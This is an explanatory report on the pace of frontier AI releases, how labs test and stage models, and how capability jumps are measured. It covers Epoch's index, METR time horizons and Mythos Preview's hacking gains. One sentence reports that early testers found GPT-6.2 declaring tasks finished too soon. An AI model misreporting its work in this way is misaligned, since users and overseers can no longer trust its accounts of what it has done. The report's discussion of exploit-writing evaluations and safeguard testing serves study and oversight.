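# Rapid capability jumps between frontier AI releases, and how labs and governments anticipate them

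## How a frontier model gets from training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The labs that build these models now replace their best public model about every two months. Many replacements are modest upgrades, but some are capability jumps, meaning that the gain over the previous model is larger than the existing trend predicts for the time between them. A lab usually tests and uses a new model before selling it. During this release gap, its staff work with a better model than any customer can buy.

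People inside the lab may therefore have known for months about a capability jump that surprises the public.

### The organisations

Most of the models covered here come from three American companies. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT service. Anthropic makes the Claude models, the strongest of which are named Opus, Fable and Mythos. Google makes the Gemini models.

Governments began to set up their own testing bodies in 2023. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) listed eight such institutions, including ones in Singapore and France. The two that recur in the history of frontier releases are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department. The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and is now called CAISSI.

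Two private research groups, Epoch AI and METR, also test AI models. Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and runs benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. METR tests how long and difficult a task AI agents can carry out unaided, and examines the labs' claims about risk. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) reported the company's next release four days later.

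### Training, and what a lab learns during it

The first stage of training is pretraining. The model starts as a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, with random values. A program feeds it text and code, has it predict the next token (roughly a word or part of one), and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this over trillions of tokens for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any document and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it is a poor assistant.

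During pretraining, engineers watch the loss, which is the model's average prediction error. It falls fairly regularly as data and computing power grow, and a lab can estimate it in advance from smaller runs. But the loss is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do for a user. A lab can't tell from a drop of a few per cent whether the model can now break into a well-defended web browser.

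Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, and an automatic check or another model scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Labs also use this stage to shape the model's conduct, for instance to keep it within limits a user has set. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, credits the result to years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the work of making a model act as people intend).

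Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the current pace of releases too. A lab can train an existing pretrained model further on new tasks, which is quicker than starting from scratch. Names such as GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 suggest upgrades of this kind, though labs seldom publish which releases share a pretrained base.

Throughout training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each is a working model that staff can test, and these tests give the lab its first direct evidence of a new ability. Outsiders normally see nothing at this stage, and the checkpoint they try later may not be the one that is released. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it fell into unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol,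 but not everyone is sold*. That may well be right, but people outside the company can't easily check it.

### Benchmarks

Checkpoints are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. On ExploitBench, for example, a model gets descriptions of known software flaws and has to turn them into working attacks. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks the model completes.

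Benchmark scores can understate how much a model has improved on its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test could not measure any ability beyond that level. OpenAI was also concerned that the models might have seen the software flaws in this test during training. It therefore built a new version using flaws from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a much wider gap than on the older test. While working through the new version, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers.

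Scores also depend on how long the model may reason, which tools it has, and what software surrounds it. OpenAI's announcement lists Astra at 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic's product page for a rival model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Astra at 68.1% on the same test. Both figures may be correct, but when two reported scores for the same model differ by 3.5 points, a gap of a few points between models from different labs does not mean very much.

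### Use inside the lab, then access for outsiders

Once a checkpoint is good enough, the lab starts using it internally. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies. They saw a strong commercial reason for this, since AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive labour and a strong model can do some of their work. The internal version may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers eventually get. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review quoted by Stix and colleagues, states that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

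After a release, labs describe some of what they learned in testing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It also reports that the models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Anthropic's staff knew all of this before the public knew the finished models existed. Benchmarks don't provide this kind of knowledge, because nobody had written a test for it.

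Before release, the lab gives some outsiders early access to the model. Business customers try it on their own work. The legal software company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street both had results from Astra ready to quote on launch day. Independent evaluators run their own benchmarks, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with its puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave or to get around its safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn described the sequence for Claude Fable 5 as internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and then external adversarial testing. Government testers such as CAISI and UK AISI may also get access in this period.

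The terms on which testers get access to a model matter as much as the date. Testing with the safeguards on shows how hard the product is to misuse, but testers need the safeguards off to learn what the model itself can do. OpenAI arranged tests of Astra without safeguards, and experts found that the model could use previously unknown flaws to run arbitrary code in hardened browsers.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

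A lab uses its safety framework to decide how to act on test results. This is a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. They work in broadly the same way. The lab names a danger, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describes in words the level of ability that would make it serious. It then tests whether the new model reaches that level. Testing done before the model goes into use is called pre-deployment assessment. If the model reaches the level, the lab must have certain protections in place before going further.

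The framework visibly affected Astra's release. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains this level as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Once OpenAI saw that the model could reach that level, it slowed the release to add safety testing. It also limited access to the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

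Still, the company writes the policy, runs most of the tests and interprets the results, which can be ambiguous. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

A system card is the document a lab publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually on the day of release. It can run to hundreds of pages, and for most outsiders it is the first detailed evidence about the model. It sometimes covers a stronger version than the one on sale. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits. Fable 5, the public version, performed about as well as Opus 4.8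 on those tasks, because its safeguards detect such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. The card also reports outside testing by METR.

### Release

General release makes a model available to any customer or member of the public. Labs increasingly give a model to selected users first and widen access later. The time between limited and general release varies a lot. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners, including Apple and NVIDIA, at the start of April 2026 so they could strengthen their software against attack. Anthropic released a public model of the same class about two months later, in June. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised access to paying ChatGPT users within days.

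Some abilities never reach the later stage. Fable 5.2 is open to all eligible users, while Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that Mythos 5.2, the same model without the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, is available only to authorised organisations. "Released" can therefore refer to either level of access to the same weights.

A model can still be changed or withdrawn after general release. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launching it, following a government directive, and restored it 19 days later. Labs also frequently make smaller changes without renaming the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, accidentally reduced one other setting, and corrected the mistake on 4 February. In June 2025, it had withdrawn an updated version of a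 smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

### How fast the models follow one another

The main releases of Anthropic and OpenAI from late 2025 to November 2026 were these:

| Anthropic | Date | Days since previous | OpenAI | Date | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | – | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | – |
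| Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 |
| Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 |

Anthropic's dates come from its *Release notes* (2026) and, for Fable 5.2, from the launch announcement. Three of OpenAI's dates come from its Model Release Notes, and the GPT-5.5 date comes from its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The other three dates are those of press reports at the time: *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025), Axios on Astra, and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). The dates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mark the start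 of a rollout, so some customers got access later.

The average interval is 58 days for Anthropic and 57 for OpenAI. These averages depend somewhat on which models are counted. Leaving out GPT-5.3-Codex, which was mainly a coding model, would make OpenAI's first interval 84 days. The list also omits cheaper models that came close to the top ones, and counting those would shorten the averages. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after Fable 5.1, and described it as performing at the same level on most work. The autumn entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list four smaller models between its two Astra releases, two of them only a week apart.

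These are the dates when the models went on sale, and it is hard to tell from them when each lab first had its model. Mythos Preview is not listed because Anthropic never made it generally available. But partners already had it when Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came out, and Anthropic's later test results showed that it was much better than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks.

When releases are eight weeks apart, people outside the lab have little time to respond to a new model before the next one arrives. If an independent evaluation takes a month, the successor is halfway to release by the time the results appear. A legislature or regulator will often need longer. Studying each model after its release is therefore no longer enough, and much depends on what anyone, including the lab, can know about the next model in advance, whom the lab tells, and who decides when to release it.

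## What counts as a capability jump and how one is measured

A capability jump is a gain beyond the existing trend, so measuring one takes a scale that covers both the new model and its predecessor, the usual yearly gain on that scale, and the two release dates. The result comes out in months:

months ahead of trend = 12 × (points gained ÷ yearly trend) − months elapsed

The size of a jump is the time the gain would normally have taken minus the time it actually took. A model that scores zero arrived on schedule, however impressive it is.

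Large capability gains often follow the existing trend, so they don't count as jumps. Epoch AI gives each model a general capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 model scored 142.67 in December 2024, and the company's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 a year later. That gain of 12.4 points is bigger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which took nearly two years. But it wasn't a jump, because it took almost twelve months, and at 14 points a year it should have taken less than eleven.

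A new model may be only slightly more capable for most users. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommended Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks, but thought that for most purposes it was not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. Fable 5.2 was also cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster, which matters to customers but is not a capability gain.

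A lab can also raise a model's score by letting it compute for longer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 scored four points more than Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index but cost 20% more per task, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices by 75%. That suggests the newer model did more work on each task, which may explain some of the gain. The case for real improvement is stronger for GPT-6 Astra, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol by seven points and cost about 15% more per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led the same index but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and produced almost four times the median number of tokens.

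The cleanest check is to test the older model with the newer one's budget. If it catches up, the gain came from the budget.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Single benchmarks are a poor way to track progress. They tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so there may be no test that gives an informative score for both an old model and a new one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

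The formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, its ECI score. Each benchmark has two parameters, a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected benchmark score is 50% when C equals D, and it approaches 100% as C rises above D and zero as C falls below D.

A fitting program looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce a table of models' benchmark scores. It relies mostly on models that took more than one test. Suppose an old model and a middling one both took test X, while the middling one and a new one both took test Y. The middling model's two results show how much harder Y is than X, so the program can place the old and new models on one scale. Epoch doesn't feed in release dates or computing power, so the upward trend over time comes from the benchmark scores.

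Epoch's scale has arbitrary units, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in principle a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The slope determines how dramatic ordinary progress looks on a given test. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. A benchmark score that quadruples in a year may therefore reflect steady progress on a steep test.

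The index assumes that a single number can capture a model's capabilities, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, states. This is only roughly true. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Going from Fable 5.1 to Astra is therefore a small gain overall but a small loss in software engineering.

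The input data can also be unreliable, because developers may report only their flattering results or train their models towards well-known tests. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. This reduces the problem of selective reporting but does much less about training towards the tests.

### How METR's time horizon works

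METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To set the length of each task, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

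A horizon of four hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model may finish those tasks in minutes. Its horizon at an 80% success rate will be much shorter than four hours.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the ECI, but uses the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. Epoch infers a test's difficulty from how models do on it, whereas METR measures it by timing people. This makes METR's result easier to interpret, but timing people on very long tasks is slow and expensive, so there are few such tasks and the estimates for the best models are rough.

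Time horizons grow by doubling, so a model's lead over the trend, in months, is the number of doublings times the usual doubling time, minus the months elapsed. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. A model with an eight-hour horizon released two months after one with a four-hour horizon would then be 2.3 months ahead of trend.

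### Working out whether a release was early

OpenAI's first reasoning models show how to measure a jump against the trend. The company released o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and o1 on 17 December, and Epoch scores them at 136.64 and 142.67. At the normal rate of progress, that 6.03-point gain would take 5.2 months. It took 3.2 months, so o1 was about two months ahead of trend. OpenAI's next record-setter, o3, came out on 16 April 2025 and scores 147.06. Its 4.39-point gain would normally take 3.8 months and took 3.9, so o3 was on trend.

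Uncertainty in the scores makes this contrast much less clear. Epoch's 90% confidence intervals run from 132.97 to 138.02 for o1-mini, from 140.92 to 143.72 for o1, and from 145.34 to 148.51 for o3. If o1-mini's true score was at the top of its interval and o1's was at the bottom, o1 gained only 2.9 points and was 0.7 months late. In the opposite case, it gained 10.75 points and was 6.1 months early. The same calculation puts o3 anywhere from 2.6 months late to 2.6 months early. These ranges are too wide to show whether either model was a jump.

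These ranges are somewhat too wide, because two scores are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions at once. If the errors were independent, o1 would be 0.1 to 5.3 months early, which only just excludes zero. But they probably aren't independent, since the two models share some benchmarks. A better method would calculate the gain separately in each of the 500 resampled datasets that Epoch AI already creates. The result would still depend heavily on the data. In another version of Epoch AI's data, o1-mini and o1 have almost the same scores but much wider intervals, and the range for o1 becomes 5.6 months late to 10.1 months early.

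The same calculation for recent pairs gives:

| Earlier model | Later model | Points gained | Months elapsed | Months ahead of trend | Range from ends of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.16 | 1.6 | +1.1 | −3.6 to +5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 0.77 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −6.3 to +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | 4.75 | 0.4 | +3.7 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
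| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.39 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −4.9 to +4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 1.8 | +1.6 | – |

The first four rows use Epoch's data of 1 September 2026. The last row uses the rounded scores Lee gives, and with rounding alone, the true result could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.4 months ahead.

Claude Fable 5 was nearly four months ahead of trend when compared with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, but about a month behind when compared with the best model from any lab. The results differ because Opus 4.8 was more than three months behind the industry trend when it came out, so Fable 5 was mostly catching up. An Anthropic customer could reasonably have called Fable 5 a jump, but it didn't move the frontier unexpectedly.

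Comparing a model with the trend line itself avoids having to choose a predecessor. For 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, Epoch's line stands at 161.95, with a 90% prediction interval for a new record-setter of 158.91 to 166.90. Fable 5 scored 162.48, half a month ahead of the line. To leave the interval, it would have needed to be almost five points above the line, or about four months ahead. None of the 2026 models in Epoch's September table did that. (The record-setters helped to determine the line, which makes the standard a little harder for them to meet.)

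Fable 5.2 has to be judged against a higher point on the trend line because it came out 69 days after Fable 5.1. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models topped the ECI in November. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 166, so Fable 5.2 must have scored about 166 or more, assuming the older scores hadn't moved much. That is at least two points above Fable 5.1, which puts Fable 5.2 at worst about half a month behind trend. It would have needed about 170 to be three months ahead of trend, and about 174 to exceed Epoch's projected interval for early November.

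A model's score can change after release because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 161.06 in the September data to 162 in Lee's figures, although the model itself had not changed. Other indices have the same problem. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a 66, the highest score it had given any model up to then, yet Fable 5.2 led in November with 65, presumably because the firm had revised its index in between. Subtracting one published score from another is safe only when both come from the same version of an index.

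### Whether the trend itself has sped up

All these results depend on an assumed trend of 14 points a year. If progress is accelerating, that figure will soon be too low, and ordinary releases will start to look like jumps.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools.

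Epoch prepared each dataset in four ways, because the choice of models can create a trend or hide one. The first version included only models that set a record on release. The second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third used the best score available on each day. For the fourth, Epoch also drew a straight line between one record and the next, which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

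The researchers then compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early data, tested its predictions on later models, then added another observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by how accurately they predicted the following six months. This is a fairer test than choosing the curve that best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit the past very well and still forecast badly.

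Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and the conclusions held across all four ways of preparing the data. Across those three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it.

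The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where labs can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the study doesn't show that progress will continue along the second straight line.

The release of o1-mini shows how hard a change of trend is to recognise at the time. The record-holder was then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 points and 84 days old. o1-mini was 10.5 months early by the earlier trend of 6 points a year, the only one anybody could have known then, and 2.9 months early by today's trend. Its score was about a point below the top of the 90% interval that Epoch AI now draws around the earlier trend. Three months later, o1 scored more than three points above the top of that interval.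 o1-mini alone might have been an outlier, but after o1 a new trend was the better explanation.

### A jump in one field: Claude Mythos Preview

A model can be roughly on trend overall but well ahead of the trend in one field. The best-documented example is Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 so they could strengthen their software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (one to five months). The interval for Mythos Preview is wide but entirely above zero, so this is stronger evidence of a jump than any of the general results above.

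The benchmarks mostly test exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Anthropic had announced a leap in both.

A rise in the number of security flaws found may reflect more searching as well as a more capable model. Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations, and the totals were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers. But Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in usage credits, which led to far more searching than before, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

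The software library curl allows a comparison with earlier tools, since its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so this result may understate what the model could do elsewhere. Epoch thinks that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

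Other assessments broadly agree about the attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks and calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz disagrees that the model was a break in the trend, after allowing for its greater size and the time that had passed, but he thinks the renewed ability to build larger models effectively was one.

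This disagreement is mostly about what the trend should measure. Epoch measures progress per month. Mowshowitz also accounts for the resources used to build the model, and by that standard a much larger model ought to be much better. Progress per month is more useful to someone defending a network, because the attack arrives early whatever caused the jump. The resource-based measure is probably better for forecasting, since outsiders can sometimes see a lab preparing to build a larger model.

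### Saturated tests, repeated attempts and many agents

Saturated benchmarks hide capability jumps. By the formula above, a model with an ECI of 166 should score 98.7% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 170 should score 99.4%. That four-point gap represents more than three months of progress but changes the score by less than one percentage point. The formula would require infinite capability for a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch treats such a score as 99.9% when fitting the index.

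A test can also saturate well below 100% if some of its questions are faulty or impossible. The benchmark ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test demands. Epoch treats 65% as the maximum. This sort of problem helped confuse the debate about Mythos Preview. Early comparisons with GPT-5.5 relied on nearly saturated tests, and some used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The gap became visible once testers had harder benchmarks and the version partners were using.

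Unreported failed attempts can make a capability jump appear where there is none. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 25% of single attempts therefore has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Both figures accurately describe the same model, but comparing one model's single-attempt rate with another's eight-attempt rate would suggest a large improvement even if the two were equally capable.

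The benchmarks in Epoch's cyber review differ in how many attempts they allow. Most report the average success rate on a single attempt. Anthropic's test on digital contracts counts a success if any of eight attempts works, and OpenAI's test on simulated networks allows sixteen. These differences don't distort comparisons between models as long as every model gets the same number of attempts on a given test, because the statistical fit estimates a separate difficulty for each benchmark.

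One-off achievements are harder to judge. Solving a famous problem is a real result, but a model with a 1% chance of solving each of 200 such problems would solve at least one of them 87% of the time. To tell whether the next model is a jump in capability, one needs to know how many problems the lab tried with each model and how often each model failed.

A jump is also hard to measure from a small number of attempts. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. That difference could reflect a new ability or just a higher success rate. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so a model that failed all ten may not have been very far behind.

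Running thousands of agents at once can make a rare success nearly certain. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw is nearly useless alone, but 5,000 of them working independently have a 99.3% chance of finding it at least once. This helps only if there is a way to identify the one success among thousands of failures. Exploits are easy to check because they either break into the system or don't. Business plans are much harder to check, so generating 5,000 of them might not help anyone find a good one.

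Whether such a result counts as a capability jump depends on what produced it. If the older model does equally well when the lab runs as many copies of it with the same surrounding software, then the lab has built a better system that costs more to run, but the new model is not itself a capability jump. People affected by the result may not care about this distinction, but it matters for forecasting because anyone with enough money can copy the arrangement using a model already on sale.

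### Higher scores and useful work

Even a well-measured jump in scores may not lead to a jump in useful work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by human performance. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models towards the test. The researchers therefore tried models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. In October 2026 the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

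Hong reported another test in November, with six models including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research work, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the ECI. A gap that large between models with similar index scores is good evidence that the index does not measure something employers would care about.

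Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan extend the argument beyond the workplace test in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a model that arrives seven months early may have little effect in those months, because hospitals, law firms and ministries will still be working out how to use the previous one.

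The evidence on useful work also shows rapid change. Epoch's employee standard is a pass mark, so a model can improve a lot without reaching it. If the October and November tests are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points in a month, while the number of tasks done to standard stayed at zero. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with human judges comparing the AI's work with a paid professional's. The best agent at the benchmark's launch matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Better software around the newer models explains part of that rise. But Opus 4.8, released just twelve days before Fable 5 and tested in the same later round, reached only 8.3%. In this case, the gain in useful work was at least as striking as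 the gain in the index.

The argument about slow adoption is also weaker for some abilities than for others. A hospital must retrain staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators before a better model helps many patients, while an attacker with a working exploit needs much less cooperation. In its review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, software owners would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. That would apply even to organisations that had never used AI.

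## Cases in which a stronger model followed quickly or already existed

A model's release date is when customers got it, but the lab had it earlier. In five cases from 2025 and 2026, a contest result, a restricted launch or a mathematical proof shows that a lab had a stronger model earlier than release dates suggest. Outsiders mostly learned of these models because the lab or an employee chose to disclose them, so there may well be other cases that are not publicly known.

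### OpenAI's gold-medal model and GPT-5

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the year's problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. At the time, OpenAI's customers were using o3, which had been released in April. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 19 days after the announcement.

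When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI already had the gold-medal model, which was better than GPT-5 in at least one respect. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), published three weeks after the launch, reported that OpenAI would not release that model for months.

It is unclear how much better the research model was than GPT-5 in other respects. Outsiders could test GPT-5, and METR found that it completed software tasks that take people around two hours about half the time. For the research model, they had only its results on six problems in one subject. It may have been worse than GPT-5 at writing software or following instructions, since a research model doesn't need the training that makes a product pleasant to use. It is also unclear how long OpenAI had had the model by July, and whether any later product was the same model under another name.

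### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

At the start of April 2026, Anthropic's best public model was Opus 4.6. That month the company announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview, but gave access only to chosen partners through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing.

Other customers got Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the meantime, and then Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, on 9 June. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best public model for 12 days. By then, the partners had spent more than seven weeks using a model about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking.

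About nine weeks passed between the restricted announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Anthropic was ahead of its customers for longer than that. It showcased software flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, so some of its staff must have been using a version before April. It isn't clear how much further training separates Fable 5 from Mythos Preview.

Outsiders were still learning what Mythos Preview could do after Fable 5 came out. On 28 July, nearly four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used the model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also used it to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The HAWK attack took 60 hours and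 cost about $100,000. Neither result endangered any system in use. Few people outside Anthropic could have known before then that the model was capable of this.

### Astra before and after its release

OpenAI started rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. About three weeks later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington showing politicians and regulators a stronger model. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* relayed a report by The Information that it was part of a new model family, able to coordinate several agents on a hard problem for hours or days. OpenAI confirmed the name Astra on 1 August in a blog post about mathematics, as Gizmodo noted.

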